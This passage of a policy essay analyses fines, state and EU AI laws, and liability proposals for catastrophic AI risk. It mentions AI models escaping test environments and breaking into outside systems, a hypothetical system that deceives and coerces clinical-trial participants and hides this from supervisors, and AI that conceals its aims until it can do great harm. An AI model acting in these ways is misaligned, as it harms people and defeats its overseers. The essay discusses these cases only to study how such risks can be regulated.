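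The result also depends heavily on the probability. At 1 in 10 million, the expected harm is $8 billion and the right fine is $16 billion, which the company could pay. At 1 in 100,000, the expected harm is $800 billion, and the largest possible threat is only a sixteenth of that. No track record exists that could settle which probability is closer to the truth.

Figures like the $10 million per life usually come from what people will pay to reduce small risks to themselves, and may not apply to the death of everyone. They also leave out everyone who would have been born later. Counting future people would raise the expected harm, perhaps enormously, but it wouldn't raise the most that the company could pay.

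### Competitive pressure

The $200 million in the example covers only the cost of the safeguards. Skipping them might also let the company release its model sooner and win customers from rivals. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors delaying or withholding a model for more testing could hurt its competitive position. Mowshowitz reads the same filing as a claim by Anthropic that it will lose to rivals unless it automates its own research.

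Suppose an early release would bring the fictional developer $2 billion of profit that would otherwise have gone to a rival. Its gain from skipping the safeguards is now $2.2 billion, so the $1 billion fine, an expected penalty of $500 million, no longer deters it. Society gains almost nothing from moving $2 billion between two companies, and the safeguards still cost society $200 million and prevent $500 million of expected harm. The fine would have to exceed $4.4 billion to deter the company.

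The formula qh/pA can be too low in a race, because it counts the company's entire gain as a benefit to society. Part of the gain from an early release might be a real benefit, for instance if customers get a better product sooner. Whoever designs the penalty would have to separate that part from profit taken from rivals, which sounds very difficult.

Competition can make companies more careful. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy 2026) analyzes a market in which a company supplies an AI model to several competing businesses. Accidents are costly for those businesses, so a safer one has lower costs and can take customers from the others. Each therefore generally spends more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profits. The supplier may spend too little, because it has to bargain over its fees and doesn't capture the full value of a safer model. In this analysis,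 a minimum safety standard raises spending on safety, though a strict one could drive the supplier out of the market.

Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks. This matters because a travel agency whose chatbot gives customers bad advice soon hears about it, while a developer that skips a safeguard against a 1 in 1,000 disaster will usually save money and see no harm.

### Managers and owners

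The arithmetic also treats the company as a single person weighing gains against fines, but a manager makes the decision, and the manager's stakes can be quite different from the company's. Suppose an executive of the fictional developer owns 0.1% of it and will get a $2 million bonus if the model comes out on time, which requires skipping the safeguards. The executive's share of the $200 million saving is $200,000, and their share of the $500 million expected fine is $500,000. With the bonus, the executive expects to gain $1.7 million by skipping the safeguards, even though the company expects to lose $300 million.

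The fine would have to be at least $4.4 billion to change the executive's mind. Changing the bonus would be cheaper for the company, and the fine gives its owners a reason to do so, if they know what the bonus encourages. Managers who expect to leave within a few years have even less to fear from a disaster that may come much later. A penalty for the act has an advantage here too, because it can come while the people responsible still work at the company.

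Some of the people who control a developer may have little money at stake in the decision. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of shares that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters but no right to profits. A company owned by Anthropic's co-founders holds these shares. Most of the board is elected by a trust whose members are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Founders who own ordinary shares would still lose money if Anthropic paid a large fine, but the trustees would not.

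That could make a fine less effective than the calculation suggests. It could also make the fine less necessary, because the trust exists to balance profit against the company's stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Trustees who take that purpose seriously might insist on safeguards that shareholders would rather skip. The theory can't be used to tell which effect is larger, since it assumes that whoever makes the decision is trying to keep the company's money.

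## What AI laws and bills penalize

American laws on frontier AI mostly penalize developers for failing to publish documents, report incidents or follow their own safety plans, with fines of at most a few million dollars per violation. The European Union's AI Act can also penalize a developer for failing to manage serious risks, and its fines can exceed a billion dollars for the largest companies.

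| Law | Failing to publish or report | Breaking one's own safety plan | Creating an unreasonable risk | Maximum fine | Does the fine vary with risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes | Yes | No | $1 million per violation | Only through the "severity of the violation" |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Yes | Yes | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as California |
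| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes, and for skipping an audit | Yes | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as California |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Not directly | Yes, if the developer fails to assess and mitigate it | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Partly, through the gravity of the infringement |

None of the four imposes a fine simply because a model caused harm. The three state laws leave liability for harm to ordinary lawsuits, since they keep developers' duties under other laws in place.

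### The fight over SB 1047

California came close to passing a much stronger law in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

Until August 2024, the bill let the state's attorney general seek a fine for any violation, whether or not anyone had been hurt. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the maximum fine was 10% of the cost of the model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones. A developer that used $1 billion of computing power could have been fined up to $100 million, then up to $300 million. This penalty was act-based, but its size depended on the cost of the model rather than the danger.

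In a July 2024 letter to Wiener, Anthropic objected to penalties imposed before any harm occurred. It argued that AI safety was too new a field for the state to know which precautions to require. It said the state should instead hold developers responsible for catastrophes they caused, and consider how good their safety plans had been. This is close to Shavell's case for harm-based penalties when the regulated party knows more than the authority.

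The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to legislators in support of the bill in early August, before it was amended. They considered its requirements light given the size of the risks.

Wiener then accepted amendments that gave Anthropic much of what it wanted. For most violations by developers, the attorney general could now seek a fine only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage, or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The state could still ask a court to order a developer to stop a dangerous practice.

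The amendments greatly reduced the expected fine for violations that risk a rare disaster. Suppose a violation creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe and the state has a 50% chance of catching it. With a maximum fine of $100 million, the expected fine under the earlier text is up to $50 million. If the state has to wait for the harm, the expected fine is at most $100,000. The exception for imminent threats would apply only if a court considered a 1 in 1,000 risk imminent.

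After the amendments, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI still opposed it and argued that Congress should regulate these risks. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The industry group CCIA reports in *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) that he thought the bill was too broad and not properly based on risk. But he also wrote in his veto message that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

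### What California penalizes now

Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener, in September 2025. That summer, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) had noted that this bill and similar ones in New York and Michigan all dropped SB 1047's liability for developers.

The fines in SB 53 apply only to "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), such a developer can owe up to $1 million per violation if it

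- fails to publish or send the state a required document,
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its safety plan,
- fails to report a critical safety incident, or
- fails to follow its own safety plan.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Creating such a risk doesn't itself violate the law.

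People disagree about how much the law requires. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* says that the catastrophic risk standard creates a duty of care that courts can evaluate. The text doesn't seem to create such a duty. It mentions "due care" only in a statement of the legislature's intent, and failing to take due care is not one of the grounds for a fine. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, says the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks.

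The law can penalize dangerous conduct through the developer's safety plan. If a developer promises in its plan to test models only on machines cut off from the internet, a test on a connected machine is a violation. If it promises nothing about test machines, the same test may be legal. A fine for broken promises therefore gives developers some reason to promise less. A developer can also weaken its plan without being fined, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, though bad publicity might discourage this.

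The committee's analysis shows how the bill changed to meet objections. Earlier versions had a maximum fine of $10 million and required independent audits from 2030. Legislators also narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm. Anthropic supported the bill, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to tech industry lobbying.

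The narrower definition matters because near misses are valuable evidence of danger. The intrusions that Anthropic found in its own test records killed or injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion of damage. They would probably have been reportable only if a model had deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Even then, deception during a test designed to provoke it would not count.

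A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, so a developer that never searches its records may have nothing to report.

### When a million dollars is enough

A fine of up to $1 million is probably large enough to make developers publish their plans. Anyone can see when a required plan is missing, so the chance of detection is close to 100%, and writing one costs a large developer little compared with its revenue.

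The fine is much too small to make a developer report an embarrassing incident. If a company is worth $1 trillion and admitting an incident would lower its value by 0.1%, staying silent saves its shareholders $1 billion. They would prefer silence even if the state were certain to find out and impose the full fine, unless the discovery itself lowered the company's value by as much.

SB 53's fine also wouldn't deter an unsafe release. In the hypothetical release, the right fine was $1 billion, but SB 53 would allow at most $1 million per violation, and only if skipping the safeguards broke the company's plan. The state could collect more by counting many violations, but SB 53 doesn't define a single violation. It also doesn't explain what makes a violation severe. A court might consider how much risk the violation created, as English courts do under their health and safety guideline, but with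 a $1 million limit this can't make much difference.

Defenders of the law could reply that its main purpose is to produce information. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, says that lawmakers who act too early may entrench bad rules, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. The law is meant to ease this problem by having developers disclose how they manage risks and letting the government check their claims. That information should make later penalties more accurate. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute's comparison of the three state laws, similarly calls required transparency the right place to start when the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

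These arguments support starting with disclosure, but not a low fine for hiding an incident. A law that depends on honest information loses much of its value if companies can cheaply withhold it.

### New York and Illinois

The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that New York's legislature first passed penalized risk more directly. According to BillTrack50, a service that summarizes bills, that version barred large developers from deploying a model that could create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damages. The maximum fine was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

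Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the act or replace its whole text with California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that she and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, compromised on a text that follows California's in many places but keeps several parts of the original.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, allows fines on the same four grounds as SB 53. The amendments removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases and cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their original size. For the hypothetical release, the maximum for a first violation fell from 1% of the right fine to 0.1%.

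In some ways New York is stricter than California. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. It must also file a disclosure statement that names its owners and contacts. The penalty for a missing statement is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is enough to get a company to file.

Illinois added a requirement for independent audits in July 2026. Dunne (2026) says in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* that no other American jurisdiction requires them. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement but dropped it after months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced.

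The bill version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires auditors to have access to unredacted safety documents and no financial interest in the developer. The developer pays for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that the final law caps fines at $1 million and $3 million, and that the audits begin in 2028.

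Audits address the biggest weakness of act-based penalties for AI, which is that the evidence is in the developer's own records. If audits raise the chance of catching a broken promise from 5% to 50%, the expected penalty from a $3 million fine rises from $150,000 to $1.5 million. That is still less than 1% of the $200 million the hypothetical company would save.

The limits on fines can also make it cheaper to skip an audit. If an audit would reveal a developer's first five violations, the fines could reach $13 million. Skipping the audit would cost at most $1 million if it were the developer's first violation. This probably isn't a safe strategy, because a missing audit would look suspicious and might prompt an investigation.

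An audit also checks whether a company follows its plan, not whether the plan is good enough. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law with securities law, which requires companies to disclose facts and mostly leaves the public to judge them.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act comes closer to penalizing risk itself. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", secure their models and report serious incidents. Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine a developer that breaks these rules intentionally or negligently, so the penalty is fault-based. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2, 2026.

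For a company with worldwide turnover of $50 billion, the 3% limit is $1.5 billion. That is more than the right fine for the hypothetical release, $1 billion, so a fine under the Act could deter the release if the Commission had a good chance of catching the violation. If that chance were 5%, the right fine would be $10 billion, and the limit would be too low.

The limit depends on the size of the company rather than the risk. A new developer with turnover of $1 billion could build an equally dangerous model and face a maximum fine of about $30 million. Within the limit, the Commission has to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. It can therefore impose larger fines for greater risks, but the Act contains no formula linking the fine to expected harm.

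Besides imposing fines, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability or withdraw the model from the market, whether or not the developer could pay for the damage from a disaster.

Detection again depends heavily on what developers report. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI didn't report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and hasn't said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI suggests legal uncertainty may be part of the reason, because the duty to report depends on how "serious incident" is defined. The paper favors a broader reading of the duty and stronger incentives to report voluntarily.

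### Does the Act cover unsafe testing?

Models can be dangerous before release, as the escapes from test environments in 2026 showed. Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers think this exclusion exempts OpenAI's and Anthropic's internal tests from the Act (*EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*).

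Under the same article of the Act, the exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines this as a deliberate trial of an AI system outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A test in which a model breaks into a real organization's systems sounds like real-world testing, but a company whose model escaped by accident could argue that it never ran such a trial. The argument would be weaker if the model was already on sale when the company tested it.

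If the exclusion applies, a developer can take the same risk before release without a fine under the Act. In theory, the right fine is the same whether a catastrophe starts in a laboratory or in a product. The three state laws are broader here because they require safety plans to cover risks from a developer's internal use of its models, so a developer can be fined for breaking a promise about internal use.

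### Enforcement so far

Nobody has paid a fine under the New York or Illinois law, because neither takes effect until January 1, 2027. Bloomberg reported on December 4, 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after intrusions by their models.

California has moved faster. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). The state sued in November. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) says that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards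 and monitoring, and that the public shouldn't have to bear the cost of protecting itself from the company's unsafe experiments.

AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of making deceptive claims about safety. Public nuisance is an old legal claim against conduct that threatens a community's health or safety, and it doesn't depend on SB 53, the state's new AI law. If the state wins on the nuisance claim, older law will have penalized unsafe testing more directly than SB 53 does.

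Older laws can also lead to larger fines. California's law against unfair business practices caps fines at $2,500 per violation, but courts can count violations by the number of people a company misled. At one violation per person, a company that misled a million people could owe up to $2.5 billion.

### Federal proposals

Several federal proposals would let the government stop a dangerous release instead of fining the developer afterward. In September 2026, senators were negotiating a bill that would create a duty of care for developers of the most advanced models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block certain models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge that decision in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull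 Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps.

The negotiators were the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Klobuchar said any agreement had to make developers work with government experts to test their models. The senators had not published a text by mid-September, and neither report mentions the size of any fine.

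A duty of care would fit the theory better than a duty to publish, because it applies to the precautions themselves. But it would leave developers unsure how much care the law requires, and Calfee and Craswell showed that such uncertainty can lead to too much care or too little. The power to block a release could deter risky conduct even without a fine. If a delay would let rivals take $2 billion of a company's profits, the threat of a delay would deter it far more than a $1 million penalty. But the government could also block a model that was worth releasing, and it would have to decide before anyone had seen the model in wide use.

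Anthropic offered Congress its own draft, which Politico obtained in October. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine developers and their models. An evaluator who found a potentially catastrophic risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours. The department would take the evidence to a federal judge, who would decide whether to stop the release.

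The government could block only models that could cause at least $1 billion of damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. TechSpot mocks this threshold for treating $999 million of damage and 49 deaths as acceptable. Any threshold has that problem. A more serious problem is that this threshold seems to depend on the size of the harm and not its probability. A model with a 50% chance of doing $900 million of damage would fall below it, despite an expected harm of $450 million, while a model with a one-in-a-million chance of doing $1 billion of damage could qualify with an expected harm of only $1,000. A judge would presumably consider the probability too, but could do so only for models that meet the threshold.

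The draft also concerns releases, so it wouldn't necessarily have prevented the escapes during testing. No other federal agency could suspend a model's development, release or internal use.

Much of the dispute over federal law is about whether it should override state laws. The Senate draft would do so, as would the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls the House draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but says it would do more harm than good as written because it overrides state laws so broadly. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026) argues instead that a federal law must replace the states' rules because a patchwork is costly and confusing. OpenAI has proposed building a federal framework out of recent and pending state laws, according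 to *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). If Congress overrides the state laws without adding fines of its own, developers could face smaller penalties than they do now.

Other critics object to concentrating on developers. Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, argues that managing risks in the industries that use AI is just as important, and that frontier developers can't and shouldn't manage all the risks alone. This argument is most convincing for risks that a hospital or bank can see and control, and less so for a model that escapes during a test, before any customer has used it.

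The proposals also differ in severity. According to TechSpot, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would ban superintelligent AI and imprison developers who ignored its rules for up to 20 years. Managers with little to lose from a fine on their company would then risk prison themselves. At the other extreme, President Donald Trump has announced a voluntary safety pact that relies largely on companies policing themselves. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects that any bill will have to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. This makes the stricter proposals less likely to become law.

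## Proposals to make AI developers pay for risk before a catastrophe

A developer with $100 billion that causes a $500 billion disaster cannot pay for most of the harm. Several scholars have therefore proposed charging developers for the risk before a disaster, while they can still pay. The charge could be imposed through lawsuits over smaller accidents, a government fee, rival developers or an insurer.

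### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes using lawsuits to make developers pay for risk before a catastrophe. He argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. Nobody could sue after human extinction, and a lesser disaster could still bankrupt the developer or stop the courts from working.

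Under Weil's proposal, a developer would pay for part of that risk whenever its system caused a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. It would pay through punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation for the victim's loss.

Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 participants, who suffer $100,000 of harm each, so ordinary damages come to $10 million.

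The jury also finds that deploying this system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm on average. The expected harm is 0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion. Split among the 100 victims, this gives each of them $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000. The developer was lucky that the system's willingness to deceive people came to light in a drug trial and not somewhere more dangerous, and it couldn't have been confident of this when it deployed the system.

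Courts would need a line between harms a developer can pay for and those it can't. In an interview with Filan (2024), *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil said insurance policies seem to have a maximum of around $10 billion, although the law review article assumed $1 trillion. Weil would set the line low at first and raise it for any developer that could show it had more coverage. Ordinary damages would address risks below the line, and punitive damages would address risks above it.

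The proposal has two other parts, compulsory insurance and strict liability. Weil wants strict liability because a court deciding a negligence case would be unlikely to ask whether a developer should have built a model at all. Harvard College (2026) advertised a February 2026 talk that still presented all three parts together.

Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability could leave the people it is meant to protect worse off if it raises their cost of insuring against injury by more than the extra safety is worth. This concern seems more relevant to everyday injuries than to catastrophes that nobody can insure against.

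### Dividing the charge among the victims

A system might hurt many people in different ways, and some of those injuries say more than others about the risk of a catastrophe. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for each victim's share. With qh as the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, the share is

S = qh × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA).

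CP is the victim's ordinary damages, and CT is the total of such damages that the developer's conduct could be expected to cause. EP measures how far preventing this kind of injury would also prevent a catastrophe, and EA is the average of that measure over all the injuries.

The measure is an elasticity, which is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the risk of a catastrophe, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%.

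Suppose a system is expected to do $10 million of harm by deceiving people and another $10 million by making arithmetic mistakes. Suppose also that the elasticity is 1 for deception and 0.2 for arithmetic, so the average is 0.6. If the charge for catastrophic risk is $2 billion, the victims of deception receive about $1.67 billion of it and the victims of arithmetic mistakes receive about $330 million. The developer then has much more reason to reduce deception than to reduce arithmetic mistakes.

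Weil also applies the formula to a system that creates a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. Punitive damages across all the related cases would total one millionth of the value extinction would destroy. If that value is $80 quadrillion, as in the earlier example, the damages would be $80 billion.

Weil defines CT as the expected total, but suggests that courts could instead estimate how much harm the system actually did, and the clinical trial example works that way. The two methods give the same answer only if the smaller harm was certain to happen.

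Suppose the trial had only a 10% chance of going wrong. The expected ordinary damages would then be $1 million, and the formula would give the victims $20 billion in total. The developer would expect to pay a tenth of that, which is the correct $2 billion. If the court used the actual damages of $10 million instead of the expected $1 million, the victims would receive $2 billion and the developer would expect to pay only $200 million. A court that uses actual harm therefore has to scale up the award, just as it would for a low chance of detection.

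### Why the charge is a hybrid

An ordinary harm-based penalty for the clinical trial would be $10 million, the harm the system did. Under an act-based penalty, the developer would pay $2 billion for deploying the system, even if the trial had gone well. Weil's charge combines the two. The developer pays only if the trial goes wrong, but the amount depends on the catastrophe that didn't happen.

The charge shares some advantages of harm-based penalties. Victims bring the cases, and the court can see how the system failed. The developer also has a reason to look for precautions that no rule requires. A rule can require known precautions but can't easily make a company discover new ones. Weil considers this incentive especially important because nobody knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe.

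It also requires the developer to have far fewer assets than waiting for the catastrophe does. The fictional developer could save $200 million by skipping safeguards, at a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing $500 billion in harm. Let w be the chance that skipping them leads to a smaller accident and a successful lawsuit. The right award is qh/w, the expected harm divided by w, and the developer must have at least $200 million/w in assets to be deterred. If w is 10%, the award is $5 billion and the developer needs only $2 billion in assets. It would need $200 billion if it could be held liable only after the catastrophe.

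The calculation is the same as for an act-based fine, except that w replaces pA, the chance of catching the act. A developer needs fewer assets to cover the punitive charge than the fine only if a winning lawsuit is more likely than an inspector finding the missing safeguards.

### Can a jury estimate the risk?

If the jury in the clinical trial case had put the chance of a catastrophe at 2% instead of 0.2%, the award would have been $20 billion. At 0.02%, it would have been $200 million.

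Weil suggests that juries could rely on experts who test AI models. For each route to a catastrophe, the experts would estimate the chance that the system could take it and the chance that it would if it could. If those chances were 5% and 1%, the route would add 0.05% to the risk, or $500 million of expected harm for a $1 trillion catastrophe. The sum of these risks would be a lower bound, since it leaves out routes nobody has thought of.

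The jury would have to judge the risk as a reasonable developer would have seen it at the time of deployment. The accident is evidence that the system was dangerous, but it also makes a catastrophe from that system less likely, because the developer will probably withdraw it. Weil thinks neither effect should change the jury's estimate, though the accident may reveal what the developer should have known.

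The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a more mechanical approach, in which a fixed formula raises damages as more of the warning signs on a checklist apply. Weil doubts that this would remove much discretion, because many of the items aren't yes-or-no questions. If someone found a better formula, a legislature could write it into law.

Weil told Filan that juries don't have to be accurate in each case as long as they are right on average, because developers respond to what they expect to pay. This is true for a risk-neutral company that can pay any award. But a company that can pay an award that is ten times too low may be unable to pay all of one that is ten times too high. It would then pay too little on average, even if the awards were right on average. It would also be very hard to find out whether juries were right on average about one-in-a-million risks.

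Weil also replies that every policy on AI risk depends on some estimate of how large the risk is, and that a jury makes its estimate later than a regulator, with more evidence. Regulators must also know which precautions work. This is a good argument where nobody knows how to reduce the risk. It is weaker for simple precautions, because a regulator can require them without knowing the exact risk, while a jury has to choose a number.

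Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects courts' estimates to vary widely and to ignore much of the available information. If awards are this unpredictable, developers might decide that good lawyers are a more reliable investment than safety research.

### Warnings that are suppressed or never come

Charging developers for small accidents gives them a reason to prevent those accidents, even by methods that don't prevent large ones. A developer might train its model not to deceive people in clinical trials without making it less likely to deceive people when more is at stake.

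The formula is meant to prevent this from paying off. If a developer makes small accidents rarer without reducing the risk of a catastrophe, CT falls and the award in each remaining case rises. If the fictional developer cuts the chance of a successful lawsuit from 10% to 1%, the right award rises from $5 billion to $50 billion, and the developer still expects to pay $500 million.

This protection fails once the developer can't pay the award. If the chance of a lawsuit falls to 0.1%, the right award is $500 billion, but the company has only $100 billion, so it expects to pay $100 million. It avoids $400 million of the expected charge without making a catastrophe any less likely. If courts calculate CT from actual harm, the formula gives no protection, because halving the chance of a lawsuit halves the expected charge.

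Some catastrophes might also come without warning. For example, a system could hide its aims until it was able to cause enormous harm. In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil accepts that the proposal wouldn't work for risks like these, and that they may need other policies.

Weil's partial reply is that expecting a lawsuit is enough to deter developers, even if none ever happens. A dangerous system might reveal itself early because its only goal is to finish its current task, or because it tries to seize resources and fails. Developers usually can't rule this out.

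The break-ins during safety tests in 2026 suggest that minor incidents sometimes come before a catastrophe. But some of the victims noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and the prospect of billions in punitive damages would have given the company a strong reason not to tell them. Weil's proposal would therefore work better alongside audits or inspections that find incidents without the developer's help.

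### What American law would have to change

American courts normally award punitive damages only if the defendant acted maliciously or recklessly, which would be hard to prove against most developers. The Constitution's due process clause also limits how far punitive damages can exceed ordinary ones. In the clinical trial example, the punitive damages are 200 times the ordinary ones. Weil notes that some precedents support high multiples, but courts have been reluctant to allow them.

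Weil argues that the purpose of punitive damages supports the change, since ordinary damages deter too little whether or not the defendant was reckless. Polinsky and Shavell argued decades ago that courts should base punitive damages on the defendant's chance of escaping liability. Courts haven't adopted that rule, and Weil doesn't expect them to adopt the broader one on their own.

A state legislature could remove the recklessness requirement by statute, which might also ease the constitutional problem by giving companies clear notice. But Weil acknowledges that when legislatures change liability rules, they almost always make it harder to sue.

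Wrongful death law would also need to change. In nearly every state, damages for a death don't include the value of the victim's life to the victim. Applied literally, this rule would set the damages for a quick and painless human extinction at zero, because no relatives would be left to suffer a loss. Weil doubts a court would apply it that way, but would like legislatures to fix the rule.

An award of $20 million for a $100,000 injury could also tempt people to exaggerate injuries or seek them out. Weil has suggested that some of the punitive damages might go to someone other than the victim, which would reduce this temptation but weaken the incentive to sue.

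### A government fee for each training run

The government could charge developers in advance instead of waiting for a warning accident. Weil is wary of taxing AI risk. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, but one AI model can be much more dangerous than another of the same size, and nobody can measure the difference well before release.

Trout's 2024 paper proposes a way to estimate the risk. Developers who train models with more than a certain amount of computation would have to join a government insurance program and pay a fee for each training run. A government agency would estimate how bad each kind of disaster would be, and experts, including the developers, would estimate its likelihood in a regular survey.

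The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted. If respondents predict that 10% of them will put a risk at 1 in 1,000, and 20% do, those who gave that answer earn a bonus. People tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so they usually expect it to be more common than others predict. So each person does best by answering honestly, as long as they expect most others to do the same.

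Developers pay the fees, so they have a reason to give low estimates. Trout suggests making the bonus very large, or ignoring a developer's answers when setting its own fee, and making sure that most respondents are independent. But a developer whose answers affect only its rivals' fees may want to exaggerate.

The fee also has to depend on the precautions a developer takes. Trout criticizes the fees that the American government charged nuclear plants for similar protection, because they depended only on a plant's maximum power and so gave operators no reason to run it more safely. Trout's own fee would depend on the amount of computation, and could have the same weakness. Suppose experts believe that half of all developers skip the $200 million safeguards. They would put the average expected harm at $250 million, and a developer would pay that whether or not it kept the safeguards. If the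 experts surveyed gave separate estimates for models with and without the safeguards, the fee would be $500 million without them and zero with them, so the developer would keep them.

A developer that has paid the fee may also have less reason to prevent harm later, like the tank owner who has paid a fine and then notices a crack. To preserve that incentive, the developer would have to remain liable for at least part of the harm. The program would not insure anyone against extinction, since the government couldn't pay either, and Trout acknowledges that the fee would in that case be a tax.

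The government would spend some of the fees on safety research, which companies tend to underfund because their rivals benefit too. Developers would choose the projects, and the government would add more money to those with more contributors. Under the standard formula, four contributions of $1 million would bring a project $16 million in total, while a single contribution of $4 million would attract no public money.

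### Making rivals share the bill

Friedman proposed in 2025 that if one developer caused more harm than it could pay for, the other leading developers should have to pay the rest. He calls this shared residual liability and modeled it on the state funds through which American insurers cover the debts of insolvent competitors. Each developer's share would depend on its riskiness, estimated from measures such as its computing power, model size and AI revenue.

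The responsible developer would normally have to use up its own assets first. That limits moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears the cost, but it also leaves the developer's own incentives almost unchanged. The fictional company would still expect to lose only $100 million from a disaster and would save $200 million by skipping the safeguards.

The company's rivals would press it to keep the safeguards. Suppose four other developers have $100 billion each and would have to pay the remaining $400 billion. Skipping the safeguards would gain the first company only $100 million on balance, but would give its rivals a combined expected loss of $400 million. The rivals would be better off paying it anything up to $400 million to keep the safeguards, and it would accept anything over $100 million. The developers could also agree on common safety standards, audit one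 another or share research. Friedman suggests explicitly exempting such cooperation from antitrust law to remove the legal risk.

This works only if rivals can see what precautions a company is taking, and companies guard such information closely. Each rival would also prefer to leave the monitoring to the others. An AI disaster might make investors abandon the whole industry, so the rivals could lose much of their value just when they had to pay. Even their combined assets might be worth far less than the harm from something like a pandemic.

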